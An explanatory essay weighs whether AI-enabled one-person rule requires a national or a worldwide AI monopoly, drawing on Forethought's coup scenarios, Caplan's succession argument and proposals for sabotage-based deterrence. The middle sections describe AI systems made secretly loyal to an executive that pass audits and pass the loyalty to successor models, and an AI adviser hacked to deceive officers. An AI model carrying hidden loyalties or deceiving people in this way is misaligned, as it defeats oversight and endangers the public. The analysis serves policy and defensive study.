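# Does one-person rule through AI require a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, or only a national one?

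## What one-person rule means and what the ruler might need a monopoly of

One-person rule through artificial intelligence is a hypothetical form of government in which a single person commands machines that fight, police and administer a country, and can therefore have orders enforced without the willing cooperation of other people. No such ruler exists, and today's AI could not support one. It would require more capable systems, especially for physical work, because current software can identify a face in a crowd but cannot arrest anyone. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether the ruler's advantage in AI would have to cover one country's forces, everyone inside that country, or the whole world.

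### Why rulers have needed other people

The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that government rests on opinion: people obey because they think the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. Hume notes that a tyrant's own bodily strength reaches "but a small way". A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could use his mamluks or praetorian guards to drive ordinary subjects by force, but he had to lead the soldiers themselves "like men, by their opinion".

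In *The Dictator's Handbook*, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) give rough sizes for a leader's "winning coalition", the people the leader must keep happy to stay in office. For an American president, it is about 35 million voters. For Kim Jong-il, who then ruled North Korea, the people they surveyed disagreed over whether it was seven or eight. A small coalition is cheap, but the ruler has to keep paying it. Robert Mugabe kept paying Zimbabwe's senior army officers through cholera, drought and famine. Julius Caesar's friends killed him after he tried to lighten the people's burdens at his friends' expense.

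Seven or eight people cannot control a country by themselves. They matter because each can deliver or withhold the cooperation of many others. So an order can fail at the top, when a general changes sides, or at the bottom, when soldiers refuse to shoot. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the second kind of failure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocracies still need humans to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane those humans will be.

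### What AI could take over

A country's enforcement is the armed forces, police, surveillance and administration that make orders effective inside it. AI has advanced furthest in surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of monitoring people on a large scale. Administration could follow. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that governments now detect and punish only some breaches of the law because officials' attention is limited. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could find and penalise even the most minor offence. The paper calls this "perfect enforcement" and raises concerns that it would make civil disobedience impossible and could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents.

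Force is the hardest part of ruling to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots, designed to be completely loyal, and uses them to put down uprisings. Business Today (2026) reported Amodei's warning that a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the ruler could then replace even the allies who helped in the takeover.

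None of this amounts to one-person rule unless one person controls the machines. If a drone army takes orders from six generals, the ruler has a winning coalition of six and still depends on their support. Machines also need repairs, electricity and new chips, and as long as people do that work, they can in principle stop. The word "willing" in the definition partly resolves this, because a technician forced to work by armed drones is cooperating, but not willingly. It is unclear how many technicians a ruler could coerce this way before needing people's willing cooperation again.

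The machines must also be capable enough to replace people. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Such a system could staff a ministry, but prisons and border posts also need physical work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) therefore assumes robots that can fully replace human soldiers, along with other abilities far beyond those of AI at the time. A few months later, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cited the relatively slow progress of robotics as a reason to doubt that a country ahead in AI could quickly turn its lead into weapons.

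### Four meanings of "monopoly on AI"

Writers use the phrase, or something close to it, for at least four different positions:

- Control of the software that runs the state's own forces. The drones and police databases take orders from one person. Other people in the country may have AI just as good, but they do not have the drones.
- A national monopoly. Nobody else inside the country has comparable AI, whatever exists abroad.
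- A lead over all foreign powers. The ruler's country has the most capable AI in existence, and the others follow at some distance.
- A worldwide monopoly. Nobody else anywhere has comparable AI.

Only some of these conditions include others. A worldwide monopoly includes a national one, but a lead over foreigners does not, since the leading country might contain several equally capable AI companies that the ruler doesn't control. A ruler could also control the state's forces without any advantage in AI, using software bought from abroad. Much also depends on what counts as "comparable". For a ruler's purposes, somebody else's AI is comparable if it is good enough to contest the ruler's own, for instance by breaking into the drones or hiding people from surveillance.

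The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given moment, released or not. A leader's lead, which is also the follower's lag, is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Diffusion, the spread of a capability to others through sale, publication, copying, theft or independent rediscovery, shortens that time. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the plainest form of diffusion. They make it easier to gain control of a state's forces but harder to keep a national monopoly, because dissidents can download the same models as the interior ministry.

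The American monopoly on atomic weapons shows how a worldwide monopoly can end. By the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, it lasted a little over four years, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Spies had helped the Soviet programme.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Using that advantage would create what Bostrom had earlier called a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A democratic world republic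 could be a singleton, so a singleton need not be a tyranny.

Bostrom's definition describes an ability that its holder may never use. The blogger pimpale objects to this in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* and adds a plausible will to act to the definition, arguing that a weapon nobody would ever fire hardly counts. Bostrom's version seems more useful for discussing one-person rule. A cabinet and a sole ruler might command the same weapons but differ completely in what they would do with them, and it helps to have a term for the ability they share.

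The usual example of an unused advantage is America's atomic monopoly. Several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. People dispute whether the United States could have dominated the world in those years. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by Grace (2014), one reader thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities before Moscow recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans. Grace's own comment, which bears more directly on one-person rule, was that even if the country could have dominated the world that way, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so.

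A country could be well ahead in AI, or even alone in having it, and still be unable to dictate to others. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough, and points to the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Between great powers, the obstacle is nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance entirely, from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact.

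In a multipolar world, by contrast, several powers have advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) mentions treaties that could produce such a world by halting progress before anyone gains a decisive advantage. It could also come about if the leaders advance close together. Whether they do depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress in which AI does the research that improves AI, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. pimpale argues that if the explosion took hours or weeks, the first project to enter it would leave everyone else far behind, but if it took months or years, several projects might go through it side by side.

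A multipolar world preserves the possibility of an outside check, meaning anything foreign powers do, or cause by existing, that limits or ends a ruler's hold on a country. Bostrom's 2005 note lists several such checks. Other states may invade a badly governed country or overtake it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the sight of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. He observes that none of these checks would operate under a bad singleton.

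### Seizing, holding and extending power

Discussions of AI and tyranny often treat three stages as one. Seizing a country may take a night or a few months. Holding it means keeping control for decades against opponents at home and abroad who adapt. Extending rule means gaining power over other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for instance, moves in two sentences from a state with a strategic monopoly over its rivals to a surveillance system that might make a regime unshakable at home. Yet a ruler with no power over other countries could use the same surveillance system.

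Suppose that the president of a middling country with no AI industry has bought fifty thousand police drones that obey the president alone and run on an open-weight model two years behind the frontier. On the night when the president dissolves parliament, the two-year lag hardly matters, because the opposition cannot stop the drones by morning, even though it may well have better AI on its laptops. The lag matters more if the president wants to rule for thirty years. As the frontier advances, a neighbour's intelligence service might learn in the eighth year to take over the drones, or smuggle in tools that hide dissidents from them. The president still doesn't need better AI than the neighbour, but must stay close enough behind to keep the drones secure. Conquering the neighbour would take much more, because it has newer drones and an ally with nuclear weapons.

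The requirement can also fall from one stage to the next. If the usurper is instead the head of an AI company, with no drones and no authority over the army, the first night is probably the hardest part, because it requires AI good enough to defeat or capture the state's forces. Once in command of those forces, the same person might manage with less capable AI.

### The positions and what divides them

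One view is that a person whose AI runs a country's enforcement can rule that country whatever AI exists elsewhere. A contrary view is that rival AI powers abroad would check or overturn such a ruler, who would therefore have to outmatch them too. A third view is that rule over the leading AI country could grow into rule over the world. The first and third views are compatible, because a ruler who needed only domestic control to rule the leading country could still go on to extend that rule abroad.

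They disagree on four questions. Does the ruler's AI have to be the best in the world, or only good enough to control a population that has little AI of its own? How long does a lead last before the technology spreads and others catch up? Can a lead of months be decisive, or does it take longer than that to turn better software into power over other countries? Would foreign governments act against such a ruler, or come to terms? A short lead makes it harder to conquer other countries, but it threatens a ruler who stays at home only if someone abroad is willing to take advantage of it.

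## The case that control of one country's forces is enough

People resist a ruler inside the ruler's own country. A protester in the capital faces that country's police, and better robots abroad don't help the protester unless a foreign government sends them. This is the main reason to think a ruler needs to outmatch only the soldiers, strikers and dissidents at home.

The fullest version of the argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought in April 2025. They say their analysis makes no strong assumption about the number of leading AI projects. They think a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely, but that executives or senior officials might also seize power in a world with several similarly capable AI companies. The argument therefore doesn't require a worldwide monopoly, but it does require AI that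 surpasses top human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy.

"AI-Enabled Coups" names three risk factors: AI openly loyal to a leader, AI secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Each requires a different advantage.

### AI openly loyal to the head of state

Forethought calls AI "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person ahead of the law or the institution it works for. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, describes how an American president might acquire a singularly loyal army. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China pushes the United States to put AI into its forces quickly. The president says that military robots should of course obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has supporters and a record of punishing opponents,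 and gets the policy through.

The president can then ignore courts and legislators a little more each year. If people protest, robots clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. If officials won't cooperate, the president sacks or jails them and gives their work to AI. Davidson expects such a president to use as little force as possible, because the president benefits if people still think the government is legitimate.

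The president in this story never has better AI than anyone else. Davidson says that no brilliant AI adviser is necessary because the strategy is "just quite obvious". Someone without the president's legal authority would need technical superiority to do the same thing. The plan requires robots that can replace soldiers and whose software follows the president's orders.

A military might accept such software despite the obvious danger. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. A robot that could refuse an illegal order would have to judge legality for itself, and commanders may not trust it to do so in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about the law. War, or the threat of it, would leave less time to settle the matter. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to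 limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its literal text would make a loyal robot army illegal.

He thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of this kind of takeover, since their leaders have already removed many of the obstacles to it. Russia has no frontier AI company, so including it makes most sense if a ruler can take over without a lead in AI.

A ruler who bought AI abroad would need a willing seller. Davidson told AXRP that a Western refusal to sell would probably only delay such purchases, because China would in time develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. But the supplier might have hidden something in the software that let it secretly control the ruler's drones. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a similar worry: a country offered AI with safeguards against coups might suspect the seller of tampering with other things too.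 A ruler could keep the supplier from switching the AI off by running an open-weight model on government computers, but the model might still have hidden behaviour from its training.

### Secretly loyal AI

The head of an AI company cannot openly order an army to obey, and would need AI that appears to serve the army but secretly follows the executive's instructions. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successor, and later generations end up running military equipment.

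In one of the report's scenarios, the US government consolidates all frontier AI development in Project Prometheus in 2030, led by the fictional Nathan Reeves. He fears the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and on his AI's advice he has every new system made secretly loyal to him. The systems pass rigorous security tests and the military adopts them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

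Reeves has to get the software past its auditors. Forethought says auditors might miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is too weak to find it, or because the company doesn't let them see enough of the model's internals and training data. So part of the lead Reeves needs can come from secrecy.

In the story, Prometheus has also "eclipsed all competitors", which makes the deception easier. But a foreign competitor would make it harder only if it could examine the software. A Chinese laboratory with excellent detection tools could not use them on American combat robots unless it stole the model or the Americans asked for its help.

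A second American company is a more serious obstacle. Davidson suggests that two companies could audit each other's systems, and that the military could install both companies' AI on every robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. A conspirator would then have to corrupt both systems, so this route is much easier with something close to a national monopoly, which the president with an openly loyal army doesn't need.

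It is also technically harder. Even if a company deletes its records, a copy of the model might still exist somewhere, and five years later someone could discover a test that exposes it. Davidson also doubts that one model would run a whole army. He expects hundreds of different AI systems to control different pieces of equipment, with contractors reviewing the designs, and he thinks it might be impossible to keep all of them secretly loyal.

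### Exclusive access to the best AI

Exclusive access comes closest to what people usually mean by a monopoly on AI. Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to shrink because costs rise or a government merges them. Within each project, fewer people could use the strongest systems as AI replaced staff and leaders restricted access to dangerous abilities. Executives could exempt themselves from those restrictions, and heads of state could demand access on grounds of national security.

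So permissions can create the gap without any technical lead. In another of the scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools, and they use them to make the adviser tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Equally good tools in another country wouldn't stop the plot, as long as nobody defending the adviser had them.

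The other scenarios require more. In one, a president uses superior tools to hack the country's own robot forces, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another, a company automates its own research, makes years of technological progress in months and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones.

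To seize their own country, these conspirators would have to beat its army. Some of Forethought's wording suggests that they would also need to be ahead of the whole world, because it describes AI from one project doing more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A company with such AI would be far ahead of other countries, but it wouldn't need that lead to take over its own. The exception is a country with strong allies ready to intervene, because the company would then have to beat, deter or surprise them as well.

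Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He told AXRP that its most obvious use would be getting advice on how to put loyal AI into the armed forces. Without that step, the plan would depend on what he calls "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI, such as that it could rapidly invent nanobots or extraordinary drones in a few automated factories.

Forethought's four military routes, and a political one that needs no military AI, differ in whom the conspirator's AI has to outmatch:

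| Route | Who might take it | Whom the AI has to outmatch | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal forces | A head of state or senior commander | Nobody | Authority over the software, and robots already in service |
| Secretly loyal forces | The head of an AI company | The auditors and engineers who check the software | Control of AI development, and robots already in service |
| Hacking the forces | An official or executive with the best hacking tools | The people who defend the military's systems | Robots already in service |
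| Secretly building a new force | An executive or head of state | The country's existing forces | Automated factories, and secrecy until the force is ready |
| Removing legal checks without military AI | A head of state | Political opponents and their advisers | Public office, and usually years of manoeuvring |

None of these routes requires that AI elsewhere in the world be worse than the conspirator's.

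### When opponents have good AI too

Forethought concedes that if everyone had access to the most powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different people and institutions could keep each other in check. This seems to damage the case that national control is enough. A critic could add that dissidents can download good AI from abroad, so a national monopoly may be impossible to keep without a worldwide one.

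Filan raised a similar objection with Davidson on AXRP, asking why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the coup. If the conspirators have exclusive access, the answer is that everyone else's AI is worse. For openly loyal forces, Davidson answers instead that opponents may have good AI but cannot install it on the robots, because the government owns them and decides what software they run. Similarly, anyone's AI could analyse the decisions of an automated government office and recommend better ones, but only the official system would have the legal authority to act.

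Owning the robots is not a complete defence, however, because opponents can also get at them in other ways.

Davidson accepts that human employees who still work in a government office could use their own AI there, and that people who handle procurement or set up the software might be able to alter it. Opponents might also break in from outside. Forethought assumes in its hacking scenario that a skilled enough attacker could seize military robots, but that attacker has much better tools than the defenders. Opponents whose AI only equalled the ruler's would not have that advantage. This leaves open how far the ruler's AI could fall behind theirs before the robots became insecure.

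Widely shared AI would help most before the robots entered service, when legislators could use it to study the contracts and auditors to look for hidden loyalties. Forethought therefore recommends sharing capabilities with auditors, legislators from all the major parties and many of an AI company's employees. Once the robots were on the streets and obeyed one person, these people could do less about their situation, even though they would know more about it.

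The concession is also narrower than the critic suggests. Forethought makes it in a discussion of exclusive access, which covers coups that could happen even if the state had not widely adopted military AI. It applies equally to secret loyalties, which capable auditors could expose, but it weakens the argument about openly loyal forces much less.

### How small a force can be

A conspirator might not need to command most of the country's forces. Forethought says that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could prevent others from intervening. According to Time's *How to Seize a Country*, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, and 3,500 from an army of 600,000, about 0.6 per cent, put General Park Chung Hee in power in South Korea. Dowse's work on military and police rule in Ghana puts the country's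 army in 1966 at some 600 officers and 14,000 other ranks, which would make the plotters' share about 3 per cent. In both countries the plotters used units of the national army, which had no technical lead over the rest of it, let alone over foreign powers.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain how so few can win. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers fear ending up on the losing side and don't want to fight their own army. If the plotters can persuade them that everyone else has already joined, they join too, or at least stay in barracks.

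Singh's research supports the battalion claim, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Davidson draws on Singh's book. It also shows how much depends on keeping other forces out. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's supporters spread the message that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment. They would not have had this doubt about machines they knew to be loyal.

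These cases are a less reliable guide to what the remaining forces would do, because the officers Singh interviewed were people trying to guess who would win. Davidson suggested to AXRP that 10% of military AI systems being secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But a military could also train its systems to resist a coup, and they would be hard to bluff into giving up. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz describes a human parallel, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that nearly succeeded until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Contrary to Singh, she thinks loyalty mattered more in this case than control of the message.

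Bluffing has probably become harder, too. Orbach notes that in Turkey in 2016, coup plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdogan addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. He also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Opponents with good AI might expose a false claim of universal support even faster than Erdogan did. The few-battalions argument is therefore strongest where most of the army is still human, or where its machines are instructed to stay out of politics.

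### Staying in power

A conspirator who wins with 3 per cent of the army does not yet have one-person rule, because he still needs the other 97 per cent to keep standing aside. Ghana's rulers could not count on that, as the seven coup attempts that Singh studied there all took place between 1967 and 1981. Davidson mentions a Ghanaian military government that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken this kind of pressure, since a ruler could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate.

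Money might also constrain a ruler less. Forethought compares taxes on AI companies to oil revenue, which can make a government less accountable because it no longer depends on taxing its citizens. This would help a ruler whose country has a large AI industry. A ruler without one would need another source of income and might have to buy chips and spare parts abroad.

North Korea is good evidence that a ruler can fall far behind the outside world in wealth and technology without losing control at home. The Kim family has governed the country since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s, while South Korea grew rich next door. The Kims have never had better technology than their main enemies. But they rule through human soldiers, police and informers, whose cooperation they need, and they have had help from abroad. Chinese troops rescued the regime during the Korean War, and China remains its ally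 and by far its largest trading partner. The Kims' survival is therefore poor evidence that a ruler could manage without human enforcers, or without a foreign patron.

Forethought accepts that if the leaders of a coup controlled only one state, outside powers could prevent them from using AI to make their rule permanent, although treaties against interference might themselves become permanent. Davidson similarly told AXRP that the dictator of a weaker country might stay in power indefinitely by striking a deal with a country like the United States. Such a dictator would not need a worldwide monopoly, but would need the stronger country to keep its side of the deal.

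## The case that rival powers abroad would check or overturn the ruler

A foreign country can weaken a dictatorship just by being a better place to live. The dictator's officials will notice that people live better next door, and some of those officials will one day run the country. The economist Bryan Caplan used this point in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) to argue about how long totalitarian governments last. Such governments try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. His argument doesn't depend on AI, but it gives a reason to think that a ruler who controls only one country will not hold it forever.

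### Caplan's succession dilemma

Caplan starts from the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to relatively normal lives. In 2005, Caplan wrote on Econlib, an economics site, that the deep question is whether these short lives were inherent or accidental. If they were accidental, a future regime could learn from its predecessors and last much longer.

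Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. The Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders were less committed to the founder's project than the founder had been. Caplan concludes that succession is the key to longevity, because a regime lasts only if it keeps finding leaders who believe in it enough to do whatever keeps it in power.

Free countries make such leaders hard to find. A regime that competes with free countries has to understand their science, weapons and industry, so it must let its most capable young officials learn about the outside world. What they learn demoralises them. An early version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the argument that news of the gap between their own country and freer ones teaches future leaders about other forms of government and gives them an incentive to change. The regime could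 keep its future leaders ignorant instead, but it would then fall "dangerously behind" its rivals.

A totalitarian world government would not face the dilemma, because it would have no free rivals to fall behind and its young officials would have nothing to compare it with. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He worries that governments will unite to deal with threats such as climate change or engineered pandemics, and that the union will become a tyranny. He thinks the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, such as a treatment that lets leaders live much longer.

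### How well the argument fits the cases

Caplan's (2010) main example is the Soviet Union. He rejected the idea that corruption had brought it down and blamed "a new generation of half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev". He wrote that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, starting with active dissidents and gradually moving on to anyone who had ever visited the West. One reader asked how someone as mild as Gorbachev had risen through a system that should have filtered him out. Another thought the failing economy mattered more. A single collapse is not enough evidence to show which of them is right.

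Khrushchev fits Caplan's argument less well. He began dismantling Stalin's terror in the 1950s, before he had seen much of the West, and he and his colleagues had an obvious reason to end it, since Stalin had killed so many senior Communists. A successor may soften a regime to protect himself, even without a foreign example.

North Korea has twice passed power successfully from father to son. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and came home to rule much as his father had. The country has fallen behind South Korea, but nuclear weapons and Chinese backing have kept that gap from ending the family's rule. A regime that can defend itself may be able to fall behind its rivals, the second half of Caplan's dilemma, and still survive for generations.

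The argument also concerns only a few people. Discussing Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on Econlib, Caplan doubted that ordinary citizens' contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system, and thought leaders who forbade it were simply paranoid. The danger comes from people who might inherit power, and a ruler whose machines do the work of the party and the police would have far fewer of them to worry about.

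Most importantly for one-person rule, the dilemma takes effect when the leader changes. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. A usurper who seized a country at 45 might hold it for forty years before succession became a problem, and the outside world's influence on young officials would do little to help people living under that ruler in the meantime. Caplan's argument is a much stronger reason to expect the regime to end or soften eventually than to expect the ruler to fall.

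### Three forces and two probabilities

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), a later version of the 80,000 Hours article, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes more broadly to some combination of external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. For external competition, Clare cites Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, all of which lost to foreign armies.

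These foreign armies did not have to come from free countries. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Hitler, and communist Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge. So military rivalry could check a ruler even if every government were a dictatorship, whereas Caplan's demoralising comparison could not. But all four defeated regimes had attacked other countries first, so they are good evidence that a ruler who tries to conquer the neighbours may be overthrown by foreign armies, but poor evidence about one who does not.

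Clare thinks AI could counter all three forces. A large enough lead over other states would deal with external competition. Surveillance, lie detection and new weapons would help against internal resistance. To deal with succession, the ruler could tell an AI system to keep control after the ruler's death. But Clare adds that new technology could help resistance movements share information.

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In a passage that 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. He estimates that cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would raise the 5% figure to 10% if governments regulated its use extensively, but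 lower it to 3% if people kept their reproductive freedom.

Much of the jump from 0.1% to 25% follows from the definition of a world government, which can hardly exist while the world has as many independent countries as it has now. The jump is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that rivals keep tyranny in check. Caplan's numbers also do not measure how likely a dictator is to keep control of a single country.

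Clare estimates about a 0.3% chance that a leader or group will entrench their rule indefinitely in roughly the next century. He multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, will make this technically possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. He is very unsure of all three, and says the last is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

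That last step makes an advantage over foreign rivals part of the calculation. But Clare also describes a path he calls "one country is lost", in which the government of one large country uses AI to entrench itself at home. He writes that such a government would not have to invent the technology first, because it could buy, copy or steal it. He suggests that entrenchment in one very powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. His 0.3% estimate seems to leave out this path, at least where the ruler has no decisive advantage abroad.

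### Rivals with nearly equal AI

If several countries had advanced AI, a ruler who seized the leading one and began to threaten the others could face a balancing coalition, an alliance of weaker states against the strongest. Clare notes that most countries would have a strong incentive to resist a totalitarian superpower, and that a large fraction of NATO's military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, might already count as resistance.

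Whether a coalition could hold the ruler back depends on how far its members' AI lags behind the ruler's. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its position. The greatest danger to a coalition is therefore a sudden jump in the ruler's AI, which could leave its members too weak to resist even together.

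In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how rivals might use sabotage to stop any state from becoming the only one with superintelligence. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, and other states could not trust its promises not to use them, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to race.

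The clearest trigger for action by rival powers is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) term for AI systems designing their successors with no human researchers involved. Rivals would respond in stages, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such attacks are feasible because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

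Under this scheme, the saboteur acts before the rival has the weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack. A country years behind the frontier in AI can still act as an outside check if it has capable spies, hackers or missiles. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot compete in AI.

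Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will behave this way by default. They also recommend that governments make the standoff safer, for example by placing data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects are destabilising and allowing inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja intend the standoff to last only for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify.

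### Objections to the sabotage scheme

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to observe one another's progress than the scheme assumes. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. This second point is a fair defence of their recommendation, but it doesn't support the prediction that sabotage would come in time.

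Governments must also be willing to take the risk of attacking. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence works only if each major power believes that superintelligence is a real prospect, and that the others believe this too and would attack to stop it. States have rarely launched preventive strikes, even against nuclear programmes, which are much easier to recognise than superintelligence projects. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting the bomb. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would achieve much, since developers keep backups and a delay of a few months may not change the outcome.

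Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its AI programme, and one that carries on and is attacked loses roughly the same thing, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. But neither effect guarantees that the state would stop.

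If a state made its AI projects very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, its rivals would be left with only missile threats, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, would rather reduce the reliance on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. But a resilient AI industry is harder to sabotage, so outsiders would find it harder to stop a tyrant who later took it over.

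Delaney splits the prediction into three steps. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. Delaney presents the numbers as his own judgement, and the result concerns a delay to AI development, which is much less than overthrowing a ruler.

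### Why sabotage would mostly spare a tyrant at home

The deterrence scheme in "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is meant to stop states from seeking dominance over other states. A president who uses robot police to dissolve parliament is not seeking that, and can do it with AI that every foreign government already has. The scheme would leave ordinary AI services alone, so it would give rivals no reason to strike a regime that runs its police on established models. Even a strike on the country's largest data centre would not disable robots that carry their own software, although it might prevent the next upgrade.

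If the scheme worked, it could make autocrats safer, because a balance of power that keeps any one ruler from dominating the world would also protect each great power's rulers from the others. Delaney counts the Chinese Communist Party's removal from power as one form of the disempowerment that China would try to prevent. In the peaceful outcome he describes, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown and share the future. Neither gains the power to overthrow the other's government.

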